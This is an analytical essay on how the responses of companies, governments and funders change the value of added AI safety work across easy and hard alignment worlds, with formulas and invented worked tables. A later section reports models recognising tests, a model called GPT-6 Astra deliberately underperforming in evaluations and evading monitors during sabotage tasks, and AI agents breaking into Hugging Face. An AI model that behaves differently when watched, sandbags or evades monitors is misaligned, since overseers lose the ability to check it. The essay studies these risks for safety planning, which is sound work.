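# How other actors' responses change the value of AI safety work in easy and hard worlds

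## Why total safety effort cannot be treated as fixed

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people who make and use them intend. It gets harder as systems improve, because the people who check a system's work may no longer understand it. Anthropic, an AI developer, compared this to chess in its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, noting that a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. A system could do great damage if it were more capable than its overseers and had goals that conflicted with theirs.

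Companies, governments, charities and universities all put resources into preventing that. *Safety effort* means the money, skilled labour and computing power that go into making AI systems safe, whoever supplies them. Slowing development also helps safety, but it is a different kind of contribution, called pacing. Someone considering joining the field, or a foundation considering funding it, wants to know how much difference one more researcher or one more dollar would make. That depends on how hard alignment is and on how much everyone else does, and everyone else is watching the same evidence about how hard alignment is.

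### A problem of unknown size

Giving every child a laptop would take a great deal of money, but a competent planner could say roughly how much. For problems like making nuclear fusion commercially viable or describing human values precisely, nobody knows the resources required even to the nearest factor of ten. The Global Priorities Project's 2014 essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* defines a problem's difficulty as the quantity of resources at which it gets solved, with no success below that threshold. The essay offers a rough test, which is that a problem has unknown difficulty if one would not give any range from X to 10X more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

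Alignment seems to pass the test. Chris Olah of Anthropic once drew a scale of how hard it might be, with five marks: "trivial", the steam engine, the Apollo programme, the mathematical problem P versus NP, and "impossible". *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) tries to estimate the work each mark represents. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the rocketry behind the Moon landings took about three and a half million. AI safety has so far received between 3,600 and 27,000. Most of these figures come from language models, which disagreed with one another, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude at best. Still, Apollo took about a hundred times as much work as steam engines, and informed people variously place alignment at the steam engine mark, at the Apollo mark, or beyond both. P versus NP is further along the scale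 than Apollo, yet mathematicians have spent only a few thousand person-years on it, because few people are able to work on it and nobody knows how to turn a large budget into the missing insight.

Evidence has been slow to narrow the range. Many arguments on both sides concern minds at least as intelligent as humans. *Understanding how hard alignment is* reports that earlier attempts to find predictions on which the easy and hard views differ had made little progress.

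People who plan safety work reason about several *difficulty worlds*, which are possibilities defined by how much safety effort it takes before people can rely on AI systems to act as intended. The planner gives each world a probability, estimates what a contribution would achieve there, and takes the probability-weighted average. Anthropic uses three broad categories: optimistic worlds, where current techniques suffice; intermediate worlds, which need substantial further work; and pessimistic worlds, where alignment is impossible. *Ten levels of AI alignment difficulty* divides the range more finely and treats research as a way of dealing with more and more of these worlds. Each world also has an *apparent difficulty*, which is how hard the problem looks there, and a hard problem can look easy for years.

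### The argument with everyone else's effort held fixed

The *marginal value* of safety work is how much one more unit of effort from one contributor changes the chance of a good outcome, given the effort already being made. It is usually smaller than the average value per unit. If a thousand researchers together have a 10% chance of averting a disaster, five hundred would probably have had more than a 5% chance, so the last researcher adds less than the average of 0.01 percentage points.

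According to a simple argument, extra safety work matters most where the outcome could go either way, because one more researcher changes almost nothing when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. *Success without dignity*, an essay on avoiding an AI takeover, uses this picture to encourage its readers, arguing that things could still go many ways and that humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped line that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

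Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) models how the value of effort depends on the existing chance of success. The paper is about whether a civilisation that survives goes on to do very well, but the same reasoning applies to AI safety work. Let p be the chance of success without the contribution, so that the odds are p/(1 − p). The model assumes that a unit of effort raises the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, α, whatever the value of p. The probability of success then rises by approximately α × p(1 − p). This gain is a quarter of α at p = 0.5, and about a hundredth of α, or roughly twenty-five times less, at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99.

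Uncertainty about p lowers the expected gain from effort further. Two people may both give alignment an even chance but mean different things by it. One thinks the outcome really is open (p = 0.5). The other thinks that alignment is either almost hopeless (p = 0.02) or almost guaranteed (p = 0.98) and cannot tell which. Averaged over a person's beliefs, the gain from a unit of effort is α(m(1 − m) − V), where m is the average of p and V is its variance, which measures how spread out the beliefs are. This gain is 0.25α under the first person's beliefs and about 0.02α, less than a tenth as much, under the second's. Forethought finds that, on its author's best guess about flourishing, allowing for such spread cuts the expected gain by about 60%.

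This reasoning is sound, but its weak point is α. Forethought warns that α varies enormously between problems and can also vary within a single problem, from one unit of effort to the next. It can vary within a problem partly because the number of people already working on it differs from world to world.

### How the argument fails

Suppose alignment is equally hard in two worlds. In the first, early systems misbehave in frightening ways, and a thousand researchers work on the problem. In the second, early systems behave well, the problem looks easy, and only a hundred researchers work on it. The second world has lower odds of success because its workforce is a tenth the size, and a newcomer there increases that workforce by 1% instead of 0.1%. The Global Priorities Project derives a rule of thumb for problems of unknown difficulty, in which each doubling of total resources adds about the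 same chance of success. By that rule, the newcomer's work is worth ten times as much in the second world. A contributor who treats total effort as fixed would miss these differences and conclude from the equal difficulty that the odds of success and the value of extra work are the same in both worlds.

The formula still holds in this example, but p and α can't be inferred from the problem's difficulty alone. A fairly easy problem can go from near-certain success to an uncertain outcome if hardly anyone works on it, and a hard problem can stop being nearly hopeless if worry about it leads enough people to help.

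In 2014, a reader commenting on an essay by Cotton-Barratt and Ord about how fast AI might pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it asked whether the value of work depends on where one stands on an S-curve of this kind. The reply was that the curve was plausible if the horizontal axis showed effort on a logarithmic scale, and that this moves the best place to add work to the left of the middle. On such a scale, a step of a given width might take ten researchers at one end and a thousand at the other. The rule that work is most valuable where the outcome is in the balance therefore needs amending even before considering how other researchers respond, because work on a thinly staffed problem with somewhat poor odds can be worth more than work on a crowded one with even odds.

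Estimates of how much safety effort would differ between worlds are mostly guesswork. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that if the passage to superhuman AI took years or decades, public concern could bring perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had gone before, though they had no data for that multiple. They concluded that technical research should aim at the fast scenarios, where this extra work would not arrive. *Why I expect successful narrow alignment* draws a more relaxed conclusion from the same expectation, arguing that alignment looks neglected now but vast resources will come if the problem proves serious. One critic answered that this assumes many people can work on alignment in parallel. If the steps have to follow one another, people who join late cannot make up for the years in which nobody started. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had considered the advantage of work done in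 sequence and thought the quantity of later work would probably outweigh it. The disagreement is still open, and it matters here because effort that comes too late to be useful should not count as effort that the world supplied.

### Who supplies the effort, and what moves them

A quantity is *endogenous* when it depends on other things in the system being studied. For example, a town's spending on flood walls is endogenous because it rises after floods, whereas rainfall comes from outside the system. Safety effort is also endogenous, and it comes from four kinds of supplier.

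Companies that develop AI spend on safety where it protects their products and reputation and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation, though some of their staff and leaders also care about safety for its own sake. Governments respond to dangers that officials and voters can see, largely through rules that require companies to do more. Charitable foundations and individual donors look for important work that nobody else is paying for. Independent and academic researchers choose questions that seem important, that they think they can make progress on, and that somebody will support them to study.

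The suppliers of safety work have different motives, but they largely respond to how difficult the problem appears. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-scale alignment problem would be a strong reason for much larger budgets. The essay puts Apollo's cost at about $200 billion in today's money, which it considers affordable. Problems whose difficulty is not apparent attract less effort. *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a 2025 essay, observes that problems which are obscure to company leaders and policymakers tend to be obscure to researchers and funders as well. If a company and a foundation both miss the same danger, the foundation will not make up for the company's neglect, and the shortfalls add up.

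### Two questions that are easy to confuse

When asked how others react to one contributor doing more safety work, people often answer with how much effort a given world attracts, which is a separate question.

The first concerns the *level effect*, which is how marginal value depends on the amount of work others do in a world regardless of what the contributor does. The hundred researchers in the quiet world were there before the newcomer arrived and need not respond to the newcomer. The second concerns how others respond to the contributor. They may do less because the contributor does more (crowding out), or they may do more (crowding in). Either can happen however much work others already do. For example, a new recruit to a badly understaffed field may take a post that an equally good candidate would have filled, and one striking result in a busy field may persuade a dozen people to change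 what they work on.

When someone tells a donor that "the companies will take care of it", they may mean that companies will have large safety teams by the time the problem is serious, which would lower the value of the donor's money through diminishing returns. Or they may mean that if the donor funds a piece of research, a company will cancel its own version, so the donor's money ends up paying for whatever the company does with the savings. A large corporate safety budget is evidence for the first claim but little evidence for or against the second.

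Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built two models to compare safety work aimed at AI that arrives within twenty years with work aimed at AI that arrives in the fifty years after that. These scenarios differ in timing rather than difficulty, but the comparison has the same structure as one between easy and hard worlds. In the first model, the later scenario receives more work in total, and nothing a contributor does today changes how much others do. In the second, total effort grows exponentially because of the attention the problem has already received, so a 1% boost now is still a 1% boost decades later. He calls this growth "largely endogenous". Using typical guesses from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he found that extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as work on the later one under the first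 model, while work on the later scenario was about one and a half times as valuable under the second. The guesses varied widely and Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models, so neither ratio deserves much weight. The reversal is more instructive because it comes from changing the assumption about other people's effort.

The argument that total safety effort is not fixed developed over about twelve years. The 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty supplied the premise that returns diminish as total work grows, and in 2015 Cotton-Barratt let that total respond to earlier work. Shlegeris (2022) argued that if AI advances gradually, industry will take up much of the alignment research that would otherwise fall to people worried about catastrophe. The 2025 essay on legible problems added that solving the problems leaders already understand may mainly hasten deployment.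 By September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face that July, the argument had become that effort reaches an equilibrium near the level that visible warning signs seem to call for. Work that removes those signs may therefore leave total effort, in the long run, about where it would have been without it.

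## How others' effort enters the value of one more unit of work

### The formula

Let x be the safety effort that one contributor supplies in a given difficulty world, measured in researcher-years for example, and let R be the effort that everyone else supplies there. Other people may notice what the contributor does and change their own plans, so R can depend on x. Total effort is then

E = x + R(x)

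and the chance of a good outcome, P(E), depends on that total. If the contributor adds one researcher-year, total effort rises by one plus whatever change the extra year causes in R. Multiplying the change in total effort by the slope of P gives

marginal value = P′(E) × (1 + c)

The first factor, P′(E), is how much one more researcher-year from anybody would raise the chance of success. It includes the level effect because it depends on how much effort is already there. The *crowding coefficient*, c, is how much everyone else's effort changes in response to one more unit from the contributor. On a graph of R against x, the level effect depends on the line's height, and c is the line's slope. The line can be high and flat, as when a large company safety team ignores what a donor funds.

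If c is zero, others' effort doesn't change, and a year of work adds a year to the total. If c is −0.5, others withdraw half a year, so the contributor's year counts for half. At −1, others withdraw a full year and total effort stays the same. Below −1, total effort falls. At +1, others add a year for each year contributed, so the contributor's work counts double.

The last step is to weight each world by its probability, Pr(w), and add up:

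expected marginal value = Σ Pr(w) × P′(E) × (1 + c), with P, E and c taken separately for each world w

A planner can't replace this sum with the marginal value of work at average effort and average difficulty. Effort tends to be greatest in the most difficult worlds, and a world with the average of both may not resemble any of the candidate worlds.

All of this assumes that effort is measured in units of equal usefulness. If a company cancels a year of work by an expert team because a beginner has published something on the same subject, c is below −1, even if both spent the same number of hours. Also, c covers only safety effort, but developers can also respond by changing how fast they build. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories offset part of any extra safety by racing faster.

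Economists have long used the factor (1 + c) in the theory of public goods, which are things like clean air that benefit everyone, no matter who pays for them. In *Voluntary Contribution to Public Goods*, Dasgupta (1999) describes how a person decides how much to give. The person compares the private enjoyment a dollar would buy with the enjoyment from the public good, multiplied by one plus the expected change in everybody else's giving. This expectation, called a conjectural variation, may be wrong. The conventional theory sets it to zero. In *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, Sugden (1985) reported a growing recognition that this theory did not fit observed behaviour. Cornes and Sandler, whom Dasgupta quotes, called unresponsive neighbours "clearly a very special case" when people choose repeatedly and learn from what they see.

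Economists disagreed about the sign of c. According to Holloway's *Evaluation of cumulative externality* (2014), Cornes and Sandler mostly studied cases where one person's gift prompts others to give, while Sugden argued that gifts are more likely to replace one another. Holloway's own solution is that identical people act alike, so each matches the others and nobody free-rides. This helps little with AI safety, where the contributors include foundations, companies and ministries with different aims. Dasgupta describes an opposite extreme, in which one person cuts back by at least as much as everybody else adds, so c is −1 or lower. This can happen when people switch to a private substitute as they feel better off, for example from public to private health care.

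Theory therefore does not determine c, which has to be estimated for each kind of work. It tends to be negative for work that somebody else would have done anyway and positive for work that recruits or persuades people.

### When effort follows difficulty

The level effect is easier to specify. Suppose the chance of success, P, depends only on E/D, the ratio of effort to difficulty. Doubling both leaves P unchanged, but one more unit of effort raises the ratio by 1/D, which is smaller when the problem is harder. The slope P′(E) therefore contains a factor of 1/D.

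If everyone judges the difficulty D correctly and responds in full, so that effort E is always a fixed multiple of D, then E/D and the chance of success are the same in every world. Marginal value, however, falls as 1/D. A problem ten times harder attracts ten times as many researchers and has the same odds of success, but each researcher has a tenth of the influence on the outcome. The argument for working on worlds where the outcome is uncertain gives no guidance here, because the outcome is equally uncertain in all of them, even though extra effort matters most in the easiest.

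A weaker response is more plausible. If effort rises only as the square root of difficulty, a problem a hundred times harder gets ten times the effort, and E/D falls to a tenth of what it was. Harder worlds then have more people working in them and lower chances of success. Whether the easy world still has the highest marginal value depends on how much effort it retains. If that effort is enough to make success nearly certain, more work there adds little, and a world of middling difficulty can have a higher marginal value.

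Effort could also rise more than proportionally with difficulty. For example, a frightening problem might lead governments to spend on the scale of the Apollo programme, while a mild one might attract a few dozen people. The odds of success would then be better in the harder world. But people respond to how difficult the problem appears, which may be a poor guide to D, so effort can be much too high or much too low for the actual difficulty.

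### An illustrative example with three worlds

The numbers in this example are invented. They show how the parts of the formula interact and are not estimates of anything. Let the chance of success be

P = 1/(1 + (D/E)²)

so that it is 50% when effort equals difficulty, 80% when effort is twice the difficulty and 20% when it is half. An easy world has D = 10, a middle world D = 100 and a hard world D = 1000.

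| | Easy (D = 10) | Middle (D = 100) | Hard (D = 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with effort of 100 everywhere | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| Marginal value | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Effort that responds to difficulty | 20 | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 50% | 14% |
| Marginal value if c = 0 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0006 |
| Crowding coefficient c | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Marginal value including c | 0.0032 | 0.004 | 0.0009 |

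If p is the chance of success, the slope of this curve is 2p(1 − p)/E. This is Forethought's expression for the gain from a unit of effort, α × p(1 − p), with α equal to 2/E. The simple argument holds α constant, but here α is inversely proportional to the number of people already working.

If effort is 100 in every world, α is the same everywhere, so the simple argument holds and the middle world leads by a factor of about 25.

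When effort responds to difficulty, one more unit of work is worth the most in the easy world, about three times as much as in the middle world. Effort in the easy world drops to 20, which lowers the chance of success from 99% to 80% and so leaves more to gain. One more unit also adds 5% to the effort there, compared with 1% in the middle world. The outcome is still more uncertain in the middle world, but the easy world's advantage from being less crowded outweighs this.

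This reversal requires a steep drop in effort. If the easy world kept 32 units instead of 20, one more unit would be worth about the same in the easy and middle worlds. With more than 32, it would again be worth more in the middle world. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. If a fourth power replaces the square, success goes from unlikely to likely over a narrower range of effort, and the marginal value is 0.011 in the easy world and 0.010 in the middle world.

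Quadrupling the effort in the hard world raises its marginal value from 0.0002 to 0.0006. On this curve, an extra unit is worth most when the chance of success is 25%, and the added effort moves the hard world closer to that chance. But marginal value can't exceed about 0.65/D, which is 0.00065 for the hard world, so no amount of effort by others can raise it to the middle world's 0.005. This ceiling follows from the assumption that a problem a hundred times harder needs a hundred times the effort for the same odds.

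With the crowding coefficients included, work is again worth most in the middle world. The coefficients reflect the assumption that companies in the easy world would have done most of the work for their own reasons, which cancels four fifths of the contribution there. In the hard world, each contribution is assumed to attract others. The result is again sensitive, because the middle world leads only if c in the easy world is below −0.75. If others withdrew half a unit for each unit added, work in the easy world would be worth 0.008, twice as much as in the middle world. The hard world would catch up through c alone only if each contributor brought in nearly six others.

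For a planner who thinks the three worlds are equally likely, an extra unit of work is worth 0.0018 if others' effort is fixed, 0.0072 if it responds to difficulty, and 0.0027 once c is also included. In this example, assuming fixed effort understates the value of work, and including the response to difficulty but not c overstates it by more. Work aimed at the hard world would be the better choice for a planner who considered that world at least five times as likely as the middle one.

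The example uses a single value of c for each world, which is a simplification. Within one world, c can be close to −1 for testing a product before release and well above zero for writing a textbook that brings students into the field.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model around an S-shaped success curve. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In the model, a single funder controls all the money, initially about $4 billion, and spends it on research and on influence over developers. When they varied the starting sum, increasing it from 1% to 10% of that budget raised the chance of success, discounted for later dates, by about 0.05. Increasing it from 10% to the full budget added about 0.22, and a further tenfold increase added about 0.35. Each step added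 more than the one before but cost ten times as much, so the gain per dollar fell by a factor of about fourteen from the first step to the last.

The effect of difficulty on how fast the funder should spend depended on when AGI was expected. With AGI expected around 2030, the model's recommended spending rate was roughly 35% of capital a year if safety was hard and 25% if it was easy. With AGI expected around 2040, it was under 10% if safety was hard and about 18% if it was easy. Cook supplied the inputs and says he gave some of them only five minutes' thought. The bigger limitation here is that the model has almost no R. Cook and Corlouer expect its poor treatment of research by others to be its greatest weakness, and say that if others do a lot of research, the funder's own schedule does not matter.

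### Logarithmic returns

Those calculations need a success curve, and nobody knows the real one. The Global Priorities Project derived its rule about doublings by starting from ignorance. Suppose the threshold D could plausibly be anything from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, several powers of ten apart. The simplest way to express this uncertainty is to spread belief evenly over the logarithm of D. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000. The chance of having succeeded by the time total resources reach z is

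ln(z/L) / ln(U/L)

and the chance that one more unit makes the difference is

1 / (z × ln(U/L))

If L is a thousand researcher-years and U is a million, each doubling of the total adds ten percentage points. One more researcher-year adds about 0.0014 percentage points when the total is 10,000, and a tenth of that when the total is 100,000. The width of the uncertainty matters much less than the total, since widening it from three powers of ten to six only halves the gain.

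If the field has already spent z without success, D must be greater than z, and the gain rises somewhat, to 1/(z × ln(U/z)). The Pareto distribution, another way to model extreme ignorance, gives a constant divided by z. In all of these models, marginal value is roughly proportional to one over total resources, which is the level effect in its simplest form.

The derivation implicitly assumes that total resources are z however difficult the problem is. Suppose instead that others' effort rises as the square root of difficulty. People solve the problem in every world up to some borderline difficulty, where effort is just sufficient. If a contributor adds one unit in every world, the borderline moves up by two units, because slightly harder worlds also receive slightly more effort from others. The gain is then twice what the formula gives when z is the effort at the borderline. More generally,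 if others' effort rises as difficulty to the power a, with a less than one, the gain is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − a). The 1/z rule is therefore safest for comparing scenarios when effort within each one does not depend on difficulty.

Some evidence for the rule comes from fields made up of many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt's essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce that pattern. Approvals of new drugs in the United States show the same pattern, though their slow pace may have other causes.

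Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the beginning of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields and with its square root in new ones. The number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress, but if AI safety behaves like a new field, a tenfold increase in total effort would reduce marginal value by a factor of about three instead of ten, and the level effect would be much weaker than the 1/z rule implies.

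Knowledge about a problem can also overturn the rule. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* relies on logarithmic returns, which a comment on the essay calls "essentially an ignorance prior". The comment gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but going from $1 million to $2 million would not have given an appreciable chance of success, because $2 million could never pay for distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. When a problem has a known minimum cost, the first few people who work on it directly achieve almost nothing, however neglected it is. Their work can still do some good if it leads others to spend, in which case the value comes through c.

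### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt based two 2015 models on the 1/z rule. The models compare safety work for early AI with safety work for later AI, rather than comparing work on easy and hard alignment.

His model of direct value sets c to zero, so the value of work on early AI relative to work on later AI is the product of three ratios. He used median guesses from colleagues for these ratios.

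- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as well aimed at early AI, because it is easier to see what will be useful in the near future.
- The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3 in favour of early AI. Most of the advantage comes from the factor of ten, which is the level effect.

In the model of growth, where work attracts more work, a unit added today grows by the same proportion as the whole field. If 1,000 units of past work will have become 10,000 by the time AI arrives, one extra unit becomes ten, and c is 9. Under logarithmic returns, each of those units is worth 1/10,000 (times a constant), so the ten are worth 1/1,000. This value depends on the amount of work already done but not on the future total, because a larger future field makes each unit less valuable but also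 means that an early unit has multiplied more, and in this model the two effects balance exactly. The median guess was that later AI had received three times as much past work as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, and makes work on later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

Every ratio except the first rests on five people's guesses. Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. In the direct-value model, with the other medians unchanged, those extremes make work on early AI worth between about half and ten times as much as work on later AI. Guesses about past work ranged from 1 to 10, and either model can favour either period depending on whose guess is used. The odds of 0.22 date from 2015. A reader who now considers the two periods equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1, and with the other guesses unchanged, both models would favour early AI.

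Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic assumption was doing "quite a bit of work". With square-root returns instead, the direct-value model would use the square root of ten (about 3.2) in place of ten. The product would then be 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so the threefold advantage of early AI would vanish.

The main issue for the growth model is what causes the field to grow. A c of 9 is right only if all later growth results from earlier safety work. If people join mainly because AI products have become impressive or alarming, they would have joined without that earlier work, so c is much smaller. Cotton-Barratt considered uninterrupted exponential growth unrealistic and noted that it tilts the result towards later AI.

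He could treat the uncertainty about difficulty as much the same for early and later AI, so it nearly dropped out of the comparison. Easy and hard worlds differ in difficulty by definition, so applying his models to them requires comparing total effort with D, as in the three-world example.

### Forethought's comparison of early and late AI

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) returns to the comparison with three possible dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that the earliest scenario should have priority because it is the most neglected and carries the highest risk of AI takeover. Forethought accepts both points but adds several that favour later dates.

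In a later scenario, contributors have time to increase their own resources. The effective altruism community, a charitable movement that funds and staffs much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, which would make it between two and six times as large after eight years. But governments, other philanthropists and institutions would also have had those years to notice the risk and start spending, so a later scenario probably offers fewer outstanding opportunities. Under logarithmic returns, a contributor's influence is roughly proportional to their share of total effort, so waiting increases it only if their resources grow faster than everyone else's.

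Forethought reaches different answers for people and for money. If AI research is automated by 2027, experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once will be scarce, because there is little time to train others. Money will be less scarce, because it would be hard to find useful projects that could absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. Direct workers therefore probably have the most influence in this scenario. Funders may do better to concentrate on scenarios where automation comes nearer 2035, which leave time to build organisations and perhaps include a period when money can pay for many AI systems to do research under human control. E in the formula is therefore not really one quantity, because a dollar and a year of a skilled researcher's time have different marginal values, and the gap between them changes with the date.

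Forethought also multiplies the reduction in risk by the value of the future it protects. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be about 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027, partly because a slower transition makes it less likely that a handful of people end up controlling nearly everything. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Forethought calls the study a rough research note, and its two estimators say that a slightly different model, or repeating the exercise on another day, could have led them to rate the 2027 future as more valuable. The advice to funders and people doing direct work depends less on these estimates, since the two groups get different advice mainly because of how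 quickly the field can absorb money and people.

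## Why a world that looks easy may get too little work

In the three-world example, everyone could see how hard the problem was and adjusted their effort accordingly. In practice, people respond to how hard it looks, which depends on how models behave in tests and in use, what experts say, and what has gone wrong so far. Mistaking a hard problem for an easy one does far more harm than the reverse.

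### Four combinations

The success curve from the three-world example gives a rough idea of the losses. Suppose an easy problem has a difficulty of 10 and a hard one has a difficulty of 100 (the "middle" world of that example). Suppose also that people put 20 units of effort into a problem that looks easy and 100 into one that looks hard, whatever its real difficulty. The numbers are again invented.

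| | Effort | Chance of success | Marginal value if c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks easy, is easy | 20 | 80% | 0.016 |
| Looks easy, is hard | 20 | 4% | 0.004 |
| Looks hard, is easy | 100 | 99% | 0.0002 |
| Looks hard, is hard | 100 | 50% | 0.005 |

Low effort is reasonable when the problem really is easy, since 20 units already give an 80% chance of success. A false alarm about an easy problem diverts another 80 units from other uses, though it raises the chance to 99%. False reassurance about a hard problem cuts the chance from 50% to 4%. That makes false reassurance the more serious error for anyone who thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than overspending on research. Developers may also build faster when danger looks low, which would worsen the shortage of safety work.

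In the last column, one more unit of work is worth slightly less on the hard problem that looks easy than on the hard problem that looks hard, because 20 units are so far short of what the problem needs that a 21st hardly helps. With 50 units, one more would be worth 0.0064, the most of any case considered here with a difficulty of 100. Under logarithmic returns, by contrast, a unit is worth five times as much at 20 units as at 100. So a badly misjudged world isn't necessarily where one more researcher on the main problem does the most good. Showing people that the problem is hard could do far more, because on these numbers it would bring in 80 more units and raise the chance of success by 46 percentage points.

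### How much a quiet record should reassure

A *visible failure* is unsafe behaviour by an AI system that people outside the responsible team learn about. The absence of visible failures makes it more likely that alignment is easy, but how much more likely depends on whether a hard world would have produced some.

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 30% chance that the world is hard, and that no visible failure occurs in 95% of easy worlds and 40% of hard ones. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, 700 are easy, and 665 of those have no visible failure. Of the 300 hard worlds, 120 have none. An observer who sees no failures must be in one of these 785 worlds, of which 120 are hard, so the estimated chance of a hard world falls by half, to 15%.

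Now suppose that 90% of hard worlds show no failure, because failures there are difficult to detect. Then 270 hard worlds stay quiet alongside the 665 easy ones, and the hard share is 29%. The observer has learned almost nothing. In general, if h is the fraction of hard worlds that stay quiet,

Pr(hard, given a quiet record) = 0.3h / (0.3h + 0.665)

An observer who assumes h is 40% when it is 90% will estimate the risk at about half its true level. Funders who set budgets in proportion to the estimated risk would then spend about half as much as they should.

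This mistake grows with time. If each year gives an independent chance of seeing a failure, three years without a visible failure reduce the probability of a hard world to 3% when h is 40% a year, but only to 27% when h is 90%. If the same blind spot hides failures every year, the years aren't independent, and more years without a visible failure are even weaker evidence that the world is easy.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the overall record is no longer free of visible failures, and how people react to failures they have seen is a separate question. But the calculation still applies to any particular danger that has not yet caused a visible failure, such as a model that behaves well only when its inputs suggest that someone is checking.

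### How failures stay hidden

Developers test models for unsafe behaviour before release. These tests predict behaviour in use only if the model acts the same way in both settings, so researchers worry about *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Models showed signs of this ability by 2024. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, during a document-retrieval test, spontaneously reasoned that it might be under test. The paper also cites Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who found that a later Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could recognise alignment tests and often understood exactly what they were for. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use,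 and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use. The paper studied six openly available models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In all six, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This modest score shows only that the information is present, and a well-behaved model could recognise a test and act no differently. But the paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness increases with model size, so the largest commercial models may be better at recognising tests than these six.

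Developers can also catch misbehaviour by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. This reasoning might reveal that a model is behaving well in a test because it is being tested. This check is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

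Most of these results come from adversarial evaluations, in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they show what Astra can do but are weak evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded reasoning in innocent-looking text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is good news if the flags catch misbehaviour as reliably as before. But if a model gets better at avoiding detection, flags could fall faster than misbehaviour. In the calculation above, lower monitorability raises h, and a clean record becomes weaker evidence even if the model has improved.

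Future AI designs may make models' reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

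### What happens to vaccination when disease becomes rare

Vaccination is the most closely studied case of people protecting themselves less when a danger is out of sight. Philipson (1999), in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases*, reviewed economic work on what he calls prevalence-elastic demand, meaning that people seek more protection when more people around them are infected. Rising infection therefore limits an epidemic by frightening people into taking precautions, but people stop taking them once the disease is rare, which undermines the progress made against it.

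This makes it very hard for a private market to eradicate a disease, a problem that Geoffard and Philipson (1995), in *Disease Eradication*, had also taken up. In Philipson's model, infection spreads whenever

βS / (w + m) > 1

where S is the share of the population that can catch the disease, β measures how easily it passes between people, and w + m is the rate at which infected people recover or die. The left-hand side is the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. Vaccination lowers S until the disease declines. But if vaccines cost anything, in money or trouble, there is some level of infection below which nobody wants one. New children then grow up unprotected, S rises, and the disease comes back before it has disappeared. The result holds for a monopoly and for a competitive market, and for people who plan ahead as well as for people who don't. When Philipson wrote,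 about forty vaccines were on sale and only the smallpox vaccine had eradicated its target.

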